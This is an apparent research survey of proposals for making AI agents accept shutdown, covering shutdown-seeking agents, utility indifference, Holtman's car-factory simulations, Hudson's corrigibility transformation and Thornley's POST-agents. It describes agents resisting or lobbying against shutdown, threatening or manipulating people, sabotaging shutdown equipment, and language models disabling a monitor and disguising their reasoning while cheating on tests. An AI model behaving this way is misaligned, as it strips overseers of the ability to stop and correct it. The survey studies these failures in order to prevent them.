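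Agents with other goals can make threats too. An agent that wants staples might threaten to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staple factory. But its owner may respond by switching it off, and then it makes no staples. A shutdown-seeking agent doesn't face this risk, because it wants to be switched off.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that their agents fail safely, so designers can try again. In their example, an agent meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images to get people to turn it off. They do, and they build the next version so that it gains less from bad behavior. One way is a "slow shutdown", which leaves the agent barely running, with too little computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. Their draft also suggested separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown, with an agent that wants the first and avoids the second. Another reader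 proposed that people commit to immediately obeying any plausible threat, so that the agent never has to carry one out.

These replies are convincing when the agent's first misbehavior is as mild as a disturbing picture, but weaker when it can do serious harm on its first attempt. Obeying the agent's threats at once removes most of its reason to do harm, but an agent that can get shut down by sending a nasty email won't spend a month on research. A slow shutdown gives it a reason to work, but also a reason to do something so alarming that people cut the power immediately, and such alternatives to working become more attractive as the task gets harder.

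Goldstein and Robinson call the usefulness that people give up for safety a "safety tax". They suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, then deploying agents with other goals, though the deployed agents would have no alarm. Thornley doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful, and Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sometimes carry a high safety tax.

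The agent may also want to stay off for good, which would give it a reason to stop anyone from restarting it. The surest way might be to disable everyone who could. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block such an attempt, so the agent does better to just press the button. People who noticed the attempt could also let the agent shut down.

An agent that wants to be shut down has reason to disable its makers only if that gives it a better chance of staying off than pressing the button does. If it expects a 90% chance of staying off after pressing the button, a plan to disable its makers has to offer more than 90%. Most agents could not achieve that, but very capable ones perhaps could. And if developers routinely restart their agents after fixing a fault, pressing the button offers less than 90%, so the plan does not need to be as reliable.

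Designers could ask for a temporary shutdown instead. But an agent that also has another goal, such as Conitzer's secondary task, might take steps to protect itself while it is off. An agent that had learned to maximize its number of shutdowns would want people to restart it repeatedly.

The risks also depend on what the agent counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson warn that if it includes all its copies, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none is left. If it doesn't, it might leave copies or helpers running without the shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect the agent to give its helpers that goal, because it would worry about badly designed helpers for the same reasons people do. Gwern asked why the agent would care what another agent does, and this objection seems right for any helper that causes trouble only after the first agent is off. The shutdown goal alone therefore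 doesn't meet the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, that helpers obey shutdown commands too.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. The agent would let people stop it but might not let them correct it.

### A trained aversion to resisting

Designers could instead leave the agent's ordinary goals in place and train it to dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley calls this "Reliable Aversion" and expects developers to use it as a second line of defense, after training the agent to do what people want. He gives four reasons why it may fail. Developers may reward the wrong behavior, or the agent may learn the wrong thing from the right rewards. Nobody can check what the agent has learned. And the agent may start working against its developers partway through training.

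Those problems affect any trained trait, but Thornley argues that they are worse for complex ones. A tester can check a simple trait, such as transitivity, by watching what the agent chooses. To tell whether an agent is resisting shutdown, the tester also has to know what people want. For example, if the agent answers a stop command by reporting that a database is half copied and asking for two more minutes, it may be helping or stalling, depending on whether the operator would want to know.

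Whether a model should obey a stop request also depends on who sent it. When Biyani and colleagues ran their tests without the signature check, so that a request could have come from anyone, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. The researchers also planted 32 stop requests per model in files and query results, where the right response was to carry on. Qwen never stopped, Fable 5 stopped once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had disobeyed only 4% of the genuine requests, stopped 26 times.

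So training a model to stop more readily may also make it easier for strangers to stop it. Models can also misread genuine requests to stop. Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and told to stop, but it took this as a reason to finish its fix faster.

With the signature check, four of the seven models disobeyed no more than 1.1% of requests on either benchmark. A rough aversion may therefore be enough when designers can make a command unmistakable. But the models had already received these requests, so the tests can't show whether a model would have tried to prevent them from arriving.

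### Strict priority for the command

A large enough gain can outweigh any aversion of limited strength. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a *lexicographic* utility, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Each option has a button state *a*, which is 1 for shutdown and 0 for staying on, and a task result *x*. If the human's command is *a*\*, the agent gives the option two scores:

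(1 if *a* = *a*\* and 0 otherwise, *v*(*x*)).

The AI compares outcomes by their first score and uses the task value *v*(*x*) only to break ties. Obeying and making three paperclips scores (1, 3), which beats the (0, 1,000,000) for disobeying and making a million. An ordinary utility function is *Archimedean*, meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. These preferences are non-Archimedean because no number of paperclips outweighs one act of obedience.

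Benavoli and colleagues show that such an agent never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered or causes one she has ruled out, however many tasks it has. Among the options that obey her, it still prefers better task results. They assume that the set of options is finite, that the agent ranks them consistently, and that its preferences about the button and about the task don't depend on each other. The agent also has to know the command, and each option has to determine the button's state with certainty.

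That certainty is hard to get outside the model. Suppose the paperclip agent makes 100 paperclips on a normal day and has a 99.9999% chance of receiving and obeying any stop command. If it spends the day testing the button's cable, it makes no paperclips, but the chance rises by one in a billion. An agent that gives strict priority to raising that chance tests the cable, and does so again the next day if the chance can still rise. An agent that valued obedience at a million paperclips would gain only a thousandth of a paperclip's worth by testing, so it would make paperclips instead.

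An agent that gives absolute priority to a probability can therefore give up its whole task for a tiny change in that probability. It pursues the task only when its options tie exactly on the top priority, and exact ties will be rare if most of its actions could slightly affect the button.

Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for other commands. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and people can prepare for the results, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Preparation makes obeying safer, but it doesn't remove the small chance that the command never arrives.

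Designers could limit the priority to commands the agent has already received. The agent is then nearly certain to obey, and ties are more common, so it can work. But the priority no longer gives it a reason to avoid influencing which command it receives.

Conitzer's agent faces the same problem if it ranks shutdown strictly above its task, because it will keep looking for a way to get shut down as long as there is any chance of finding one. Conitzer expects designers to be able to arrange things so that the agent soon does better by giving up the search and working on its task. This is plausible if shutdown has a large but limited value, or if the designers promise to shut the agent down in return for good work. With a strict ranking and no such promise, the agent would give up only if further searching added no chance of shutdown.

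### Nayebi's weighted priorities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) ranks five utilities but combines them in a weighted sum. In Nayebi's basic model, an assistant can wait for a human's approval, act without it by disabling the off switch, or switch itself off. The example weights below meet his conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1.

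| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing what remains possible, compared with doing nothing | 21 |
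| Task | The value of the work, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

An assistant that acts without approval loses 68 points on deference. The most it could gain elsewhere is 67 points (44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 2 on the task), so it waits. Nayebi proves that if the weights are far enough apart, the best policy in a single round is always to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and to pursue the task within those limits. If the assistant has learned the utilities imperfectly or plans badly, the upper bound on its chance of failing grows in proportion to the error.

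The drawback is that someone has to approve everything the assistant does. The approval also has to be sensible, since Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good. To rule that out, he assumes that the human rejects any action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average.

Because the weights are finite, the ranking is strict only for violations above a certain size. Nayebi suggests the agent should leave certain things unchanged, including the chance of a shutdown within a set number of steps. Suppose the impact penalty depends only on that chance. Shifting it by ten percentage points would lower the agent's score by 2.1, more than the task could ever add. But shifting it by one percentage point would lower the score by only 0.21, so the agent would do it to raise the task's value by 0.5.

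Nayebi offers two ways to handle small violations. Designers can round every penalty up, so that a one-in-a-billion shift is penalized as much as a ten-point shift. The agent will then drop its task to avoid the tiny shift if doing nothing would leave the chance exactly as it was. Designers can instead ignore shifts below a threshold, which lets the agent work but also lets it influence the button a little. Because Nayebi measures impact at each step against doing nothing at that step, small influences could add up over many steps.

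His theorem for many rounds also covers helpers, which inherit the same utilities. It requires every safety margin to be greater than 2*Wγ*/(1 − *γ*). Here *W* is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's maximum value, and *γ* (gamma) is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. The smallest margin is always less than the weight on low impact, and *W* is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below 0.1. With the weights in the table, *γ* has to be below 0.0005.

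The fact-finding agent was already too impatient for most projects when it valued a later fact a tenth as much as a present one. The theorem's bound on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra step, so even a small error makes the bound useless for long tasks. These are limits of the proof, so a more patient agent with the same utilities might still behave well.

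## The case for compensating the agent when the button is pressed

Fixed compensation for shutting down fails because the value of continuing changes while the agent runs. Designers could instead make the agent recalculate the compensation as it runs, so that a button press never leaves it better or worse off. This design is called utility indifference.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a scenario in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wants to survive has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the explosion makes no difference to what the AI values, it has no reason to take control of any of them.

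A designer could get similar behavior by making the AI believe that the detonator will never go off. But as *AI indifference through utility manipulation* points out, a capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still prefer to survive, so it might change the beliefs back. Armstrong's method adjusts the AI's values instead, while leaving its beliefs accurate.

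### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues added this adjustment to their model, in which the agent acts once before a possible press and once after. Write *N* for the agent's utility from its normal goal and *S* for its utility from the shutdown function. The agent's overall utility is

- *N*, if nobody presses the button;
- *S* + *f*, if somebody does.

The correcting term *f* is

*f* = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press],

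where E[*N* | no press] is the utility the agent expects from its normal goal if nobody presses the button. Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. The first part of *f* pays the agent for what it loses by being shut down, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part takes away whatever it would have gained from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one.

The earlier agent earns 10 points if it keeps running and can give up 1 point to make a press more or less likely. Suppose the shutdown function gives it 2 points for shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8, and it gets 10 points with or without a press. If it interferes, continuing is worth 9, *f* falls to 7, and it gets 9 points either way. The table shows what happens when the task becomes more or less valuable.

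| Value of continuing | *f* if it leaves the button alone | Leave | Block | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

A fixed compensation of 10 was safe only in the middle row. With the correcting term, the agent leaves the button alone in every row, and it would do so even if interfering lowered its score by only a thousandth of a point. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent still shuts down, because it receives the same *f* whatever it does next and shutting down has the highest *S*.

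### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested compensation on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. People can press a button that tells the agent to stop making petrol cars, and they press it after the sixth step if the agent doesn't lobby. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, do nothing, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 points after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent predicts all of this perfectly, so its lobbying reflects its incentives rather than mistakes.

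The agent earns 20 points per step before the button is pressed and 10 per step afterward, and it gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, each time it lobbies. Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the agent lobbied every second step from the sixth onward, and the button was never pressed.

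Holtman first tried to stop the lobbying by changing the reward for electric cars built after the button press. The agent stopped lobbying at 2 points per car, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 points and an earlier one at 2.5. Fixed payments in general fail because they have to be this precise. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the right balance itself when the button is pressed.

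Holtman's balancing term pays the agent, at the moment of the press, what it could still have earned under the old rewards minus what it can earn under the new ones. Leaving out the discount on later points, a press after step six works out as follows:

- six steps of petrol cars: 120 points;
- nineteen steps of electric cars: 190 points;
- compensation: (19 × 20) − (19 × 10) = 190 points.

The total is 500, the same as for a press after step seven (140 + 180 + 180). The agent can't gain by moving the press, and it would lose 2 points for each act of lobbying. In the simulation it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

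Holtman's term also fixes a gap in the earlier formula by Soares and colleagues, which averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button. An agent that is certain the button will be pressed has no such cases to average over.

The agent may try to increase its compensation, which grows if the new rewards look less valuable. In one simulation, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric cars only in the hypothetical case it used to calculate the compensation. The device would increase its compensation without losing any real cars, so the agent then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman removed this incentive by changing how the agent does the calculation.

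In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting the balancing term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then started lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own reward function, the bribe had to reach about 5,000 cars before the agent accepted. Holtman warns that a very high penalty would lead an agent in a richer world to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers such as meteorites.

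### Planning for a future without a press

Before the button is pressed, a compensated agent chooses exactly as if it were certain that nobody would ever press it. Soares and colleagues prove this for their version. The result holds because a press always leaves the agent as well off as it would have been without one, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its choices.

Compensation makes the agent wasteful. Holtman gave the factory agent the option to give up a step of production to build a better petrol line. The agent did so even at the sixth step, just before a press that it knew was coming, and never used the new line. It built the line because the compensation included the value of the cars that the line would have made.

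Neglecting the shutdown equipment is more dangerous. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, or skip this and save a little time. Suppose skipping it raises the value of the normal goal from 10 to 10.01 but lowers the value of the shutdown outcome from 2 to −1,000.

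- With safe halting, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8, and a press leaves the agent with 2 + 8 = 10.
- Without it, *f* is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, and a press leaves the agent with 10.01.

The agent skips the safe halting because the compensation cancels any damage the agent does to the shutdown outcome. For the same reason, it won't give up anything to keep the button working or to make its helpers obey the button. Soares and colleagues considered this harder to fix than the other faults they found, since the same cancellation makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

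To fix this, Holtman adds a separate penalty of 10,000 points at every step in which the agent couldn't earn at least 5 points after a press. The penalty applies whether or not a press comes, so it gives the agent no incentive to change when the button is pressed. In one test, the factory would lose its ability to make electric cars at step ten unless the agent gave up one petrol car at step three. The agent gave up the car only when Holtman added the penalty.

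The penalty also made the agent choose a helper that could be stopped when it added a second petrol line. It wouldn't choose a stoppable helper to make only petrol engines, because the rewards after the press count only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their helpers anyway, since their plans may change. That is plausible for helpers the agent expects to redirect, but it's a weaker assurance than the proofs give for lobbying.

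A designer could also give the agent less than full compensation. With 90% of the balancing term and no penalty, the factory agent built the stoppable line because its preferences now gave slight weight to what happened after the press, but it also lobbied a little.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues' formula has another fault, which they illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

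- If it watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way when nobody presses the button, so the agent expects 5 points.
- If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The value of the unpressed outcome is therefore 10, the compensation after tails is based on that 10, and the agent expects 10 points.

So the agent builds the arm. Only cases where the coin lands heads now set the payment, even though the arm doesn't make heads any more likely. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, after the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that a rival decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

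If the coin were replaced by a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 points, the agent would buy the ticket, arrange for the button to be pressed if it lost, and value the ticket at 1,000 points. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it. It would also want to prevent presses that follow good news. If it knew that people would shut it down after a success they found alarming, it would have a reason to change their minds beforehand.

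The fault comes from comparing cases where the button is pressed with cases where it isn't, since the two may differ in luck. *Indifference utility functions* avoids this with a formula that assumes the button's signal has a small chance of failing. The formula compensates the agent for what it would have had if someone had pressed the button and the signal had failed. After tails, a failed signal still leaves the agent with tails and 0 points, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But the agent now plans as if the signal will always fail, and would bet on that at terrible odds.

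Holtman's agent also does better than the original design by Soares and colleagues. In his version of the test, the agent could gamble a step's production on making twenty cars or none, with an arm that pressed the button if the gamble failed. The original agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's gambled only when the odds were fair or better, so the arm no longer made a bad bet attractive. But the arm used no resources, so the agent had no reason to avoid using it. Holtman's solution is to make sure that pressing or disabling the button always uses up resources the agent could use to make cars.

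### What indifference guarantees

Even a perfectly indifferent agent can influence the button for other reasons. In one of Holtman's simulations, pressing or disabling the button also changed car production during that step. The agent pressed or disabled the button when this raised production by 1%, and left it alone when this would have lowered production by 1%.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what else has to be true for compensation to keep a person in control. They want the agent to obey shutdown requests, to be safe to shut down at any time, and to leave the person "vigilant", meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her. They prove that utility indifference with a large enough penalty for disobedience achieves this if four conditions hold:

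- pursuing the normal goal as if no request will come leaves the person vigilant;
- it also leaves the agent able to shut down, along with any helpers;
- whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none;
- shutting down is harmless on average, whatever the agent has done.

These conditions already assume much of what people wanted from the agent. The second, for instance, rules out the building-site example by assumption. The conclusion also covers only requests that people actually make, so the agent might still act against a request that its own behavior had prevented them from making.

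Carey and Everitt get a stronger result for causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. This agent considers two hypothetical worlds, one without a shutdown request and one with a request, regardless of what it has done. It adds its normal utility in the first to its shutdown utility in the second. On the building site, safe halting scores 10 + 2 = 12 and skipping it scores 10.01 − 1,000, so the agent makes the machines halt. The arm also gains it nothing in the coin toss, because in the world without a press the coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails. Causal indifference therefore looks like the better design, though how much the agent prepares for shutdown depends on the weight its designers give the second world, not on how likely a request is.

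Neither design protects the person from manipulation that helps with the task. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants the system shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for shutdown whenever she wants it. Manipulating her earns the AI a little extra reward and sometimes keeps her from asking. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey whatever she says, and she ends up worse off than if she had shut the system down at once. A chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking would fit this pattern, because flattery may also stop them from wanting to shut it down, even though that isn't the purpose of the flattery.

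Armstrong and Laurent Orseau developed a related method, safe interruptibility, for agents that learn by trial and error. It keeps repeated interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only particular learning algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training.

### Hudson's free refusal

A more recent proposal lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, then rewards it for not refusing. Hudson introduced the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (October 2025, revised August 2026). The method covers any change to an agent's goal that arrives through an approved channel, including shutdown. It converts an existing goal as follows.

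1. Add a choice to every action: accept or refuse any shutdown request that arrives during it. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, estimate the total future reward under the original goal if the agent refuses.
3. Pay the agent that estimate immediately, whether it chooses to refuse or accept, and give it no reason to care about later payments.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

The reward for an action *a* is *Q*(*a*, refuse) if the agent refuses and *Q*(*a*, refuse) + *δ* if it accepts, where *Q* is the estimate from step 2 and *δ* is the bonus.

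Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 points, there is a 50% chance of a request that would reduce this to zero, and disabling the button first costs 1 point. With a bonus of 0.5, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button and work, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and work, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

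Under the original goal, an agent that had to accept shutdown would disable the button. Letting the agent refuse without penalty removes the reason to do this, since it can keep running anyway. The bonus then makes refusing unattractive, so the agent works and accepts shutdown. It also has no reason to manage the news. A request that it refuses has no effect, so the coin toss is worth 5 points with or without the arm.

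Hudson proves that an agent with the converted goal does the same work as one with the original goal until a request arrives, provided the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. Interfering with the button must also set back the agent's goal, as in Holtman's design, because otherwise the agent has no strict preference against disabling it.

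Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a grid world. To reach its target, an agent had to cross a tile that sent an approved shutdown signal 90% of the time, unless it had first pushed a button to disable the tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the converted goal accepted shutdown in 89% of cases, about as often as the signal came. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6% of cases, and agents with a large reward for shutting down accepted it in 9%. When Hudson removed the option to refuse but left the goal unchanged, 62.5% of agents disabled the tile.

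In a second grid world, agents picked fruit, and some fruit triggered a request to change their goal. Agents with the converted goal accepted 98% of requests where fruit was plentiful and 95% where it was scarce. Agents given a large reward for accepting did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but accepted only 74% where it was scarce, so the converted goal's advantage over simple rewards depends on the environment.

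The results for language models are more striking but less informative. Hudson gave three models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the converted goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But in that prompt, Hudson told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". The drop shows that they could follow this instruction, but it is little evidence of how a model trained on the converted reward would behave.

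Like earlier methods, this one leaves the agent planning as if shutdown will never come, because its estimates assume that the agent refuses every request. In Holtman's factory example, it too would build the petrol line it was about to lose. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating helper agents that resist correction, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents.

The case for compensation depends largely on whether training produces an agent that cares only about its immediate score. Hudson argues that this is at least as natural a starting point for a neural network as caring about the long term, which training would have to instill. That may be true of a network trained from scratch, but developers increasingly start from models already trained to finish long tasks. If such a model still cared about the outcome of its work, the designers would have given it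 a reliable way to refuse shutdown without penalty.

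## The case for no preference between lives of different lengths

Compensation is meant to make shutdown and continuing exactly equal in value, so its size has to change whenever the agent's prospects do. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (last revised in July 2026), Thornley argues instead for an agent that has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. However much one life improves, the agent doesn't come to prefer it to a shorter or longer one.

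### What the agent ranks

The proposal is to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A paperclip agent of this kind prefers ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ to ⟨3, 3, shutdown⟩, because both lives last two steps and the first contains more paperclips. It has no preference between ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩, because their lengths differ. A life in which the shutdown signal never comes is treated as having a different length from any life that ends in shutdown.

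Suppose the agent can choose a short life with one or two paperclips, or a long life with three or seven. It sometimes chooses the short life with two and sometimes the long life with seven, but never the short life with one or the long life with three. Designers can train this pattern with DReST, a reward function that gives less reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes complete preferences as a condition common to the theorems about shutdown. A POST-agent's preferences are incomplete, so the theorems that rely on this condition don't apply to it. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only agents that prefer one state of the button to the other. Pressing the button changes the length of the agent's life, and a POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths,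 so it prefers neither state.

The gaps in a POST-agent's preferences have to be much larger than the ones people have. Thornley concedes that someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown would stop hesitating if the clown's salary rose by a billion dollars, but a POST-agent would still have no preference between a short life with no paperclips and a long life with a billion. He sees no reason why gaps, if possible at all, should have a maximum size, and notes that experiments could test this. The size matters for safety because an agent whose gap closed at a thousand paperclips would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expected more than that from a longer life.

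### From lives to lotteries

POST covers choices between lives that the agent is certain to get. Outside a laboratory the agent chooses between lotteries, which can overlap in the lengths they make possible:

| One lottery | Another lottery | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 (60%) or 2 (40%) | Length 1 (90%) or 2 (10%) | Same-length |
| Length 1 (60%) or 2 (40%) | Length 1 (100%) | Part-shared-length |
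| Length 1 (60%) or 2 (40%) | Length 3 (20%) or 4 (80%) | Different-length |

Two lotteries are same-length if exactly the same lengths of life are possible in each, even if the probabilities differ greatly. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between such lotteries, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Designers could directly train the agent to satisfy POSL, using the same method as for POST. Thornley also proves that POSL follows from POST and three further conditions.

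Negative Dominance covers lotteries with no lengths in common. It requires that an agent that prefers one lottery to another also prefers at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. When two lotteries have no lengths in common, every possible result of one is a life of a different length from every possible result of the other. The POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it has none between the lotteries.

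Lotteries that share only some of their possible life lengths are harder to analyze. Suppose an agent is trying to increase its user's bank balance and must choose between these bets, where the weather is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Each entry gives the number of dollars and the length of the agent's life.

| Bet | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
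| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

It seems natural for the agent to prefer A to B, because A gives a better short life in sun or cloud and the agent has no preference between the results in rain. The same reasoning favors B over C, because B gives a better result in sun and rain and the agent has no preference in cloud. It also favors C over D, D over E, E over F, and F over A, so an agent that followed it would have cyclic preferences.

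Acyclicity, the condition that preferences never run in a circle, rules this out. Under Non-Arbitrariness, an agent with any preferences between part-shared-length lotteries must have them in cases like these, where one lottery is very likely to turn out better and can't turn out worse. Preferences in all six cases would form a circle, so the agent has no preferences between any part-shared-length lotteries. In the table, "very likely" means two chances in three. For a stricter threshold, Thornley adds more kinds of weather and more bets.

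Non-Arbitrariness is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt, since a neural network could pick up a few stray preferences without having the rest. But little depends on it, because the argument that the agent won't give anything up to influence when it shuts down uses only the result about lotteries with no lengths in common, and that result needs only POST and Negative Dominance.

### Why the agent doesn't resist at random

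If resisting shutdown led to a long life and allowing it led to a short one, a POST-agent would have no preference between the two. It would therefore resist some of the time, perhaps half, which would be a poor result for a safety proposal.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice, because it is never certain how long it will live. A realistic choice looks more like this:

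- **Resist:** shutdown after one step with probability 0.01, or after two steps with probability 0.99.
- **Allow:** shutdown after one step with probability 0.99, or after two steps with probability 0.01.

These are same-length lotteries, because each gives both lengths some probability. POST therefore lets the agent have a firm preference between them, and the rest of the argument shows that it prefers to allow shutdown.

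The claim that the probabilities are never zero is about the agent's beliefs, not its values. If the paperclip agent cuts the button's cable, it might conclude that the probability of an early shutdown is now zero. Standard updating multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Unlike a competent agent, this one could watch the owner splice the cable back together and still be certain that no early shutdown was coming, and it might accept a bet that would lose it the whole workshop if shutdown came early and gain it nothing otherwise.

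This argument is convincing for an ideal reasoner, but designers can't assume it holds for a trained system. A language model might reason in words that nobody can switch it off once it has copied itself to another server. If it acted as though that were certain, it would be comparing lotteries with different sets of possible lengths, and under POSL it would choose at random. An agent trained to satisfy POST therefore also has to learn to stay uncertain about whether its escape plans would work.

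### Paying to shift the odds

To show that the agent prefers to allow shutdown, Thornley needs a principle about giving something up to change probabilities. In his example, an ice cream shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavor. You have no preference between any of the flavors. For a dollar, the seller offers to make a flavor of your choice more likely, though he can't rule any flavor out. You'd refuse. You'd also refuse if you had to pay only when the wheel landed on mint, or if you had to accept a blander scoop instead of paying.

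The general principle is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Write one lottery as

*X* = *p*₁*X*₁ + *p*₂*X*₂ + … + *pₙXₙ*,

meaning that it gives *X*₁ with probability *p*₁, and so on. Write another, *Y*, in the same way with probabilities *q*₁ to *qₙ*. All the probabilities are above zero and below one. The agent prefers *X* to *Y* if:

- it has no preference between any of the results *X*₁ to *Xₙ*;
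- each *Xᵢ* is at least as good in its eyes as the matching *Yᵢ*;
- at least one *Xᵢ* is better than the matching *Yᵢ*.

These conditions do not depend on the sizes of the probabilities. Moving from *X* to *Y* makes some results worse and none better, and otherwise changes only their probabilities.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy the principle. One is that violating it looks inconsistent. Suppose the shop lets you choose a flavor directly on Mondays but makes you use the wheel on Tuesdays. If you are happy to spin the wheel on Mondays even though you could choose, it would be odd to bribe the seller on Tuesdays.

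The other reason comes from training. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot takes the left cup on some days and the right cup on others. If the cups are identical, this does no harm, and its trainers don't correct it. But suppose the barista hands out cups at random and the robot starts bribing him to favor the right one. Its trainers would correct that, because the robot is spending its user's money on something the user doesn't care about. If trainers let an agent choose at random between two results, they probably don't mind which it gets, and they would object if it used resources to change the odds.

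### Allow or Resist

Thornley can now derive *Neutrality*, the condition that the agent never gives something up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, if one of two same-length lotteries is at least as good as the other at every possible length and better at one, a neutral agent reliably chooses it.

The paperclip agent from the beginning illustrates this. The agent can either allow shutdown or give up a paperclip to resist it. The table gives the number of paperclips the agent makes in a life of each length.

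| Choice | Life of one step | Life of two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, for these reasons:

1. Allowing and resisting both give some probability to each length, so they are same-length lotteries.
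2. If the life lasts one step, allowing gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If it lasts two steps, allowing gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing is better at each length.
3. The two lives the agent might get by allowing shutdown differ in length, so it has no preference between them.
4. Resisting therefore means giving up a paperclip to change the odds between results the agent doesn't rank. By the principle against costly shifts, it prefers to allow shutdown.

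Resisting shutdown leads to a higher expected number of paperclips only because it makes the longer life more likely, and longer lives contain more paperclips. A neutral agent places no value on a better chance of a longer life.

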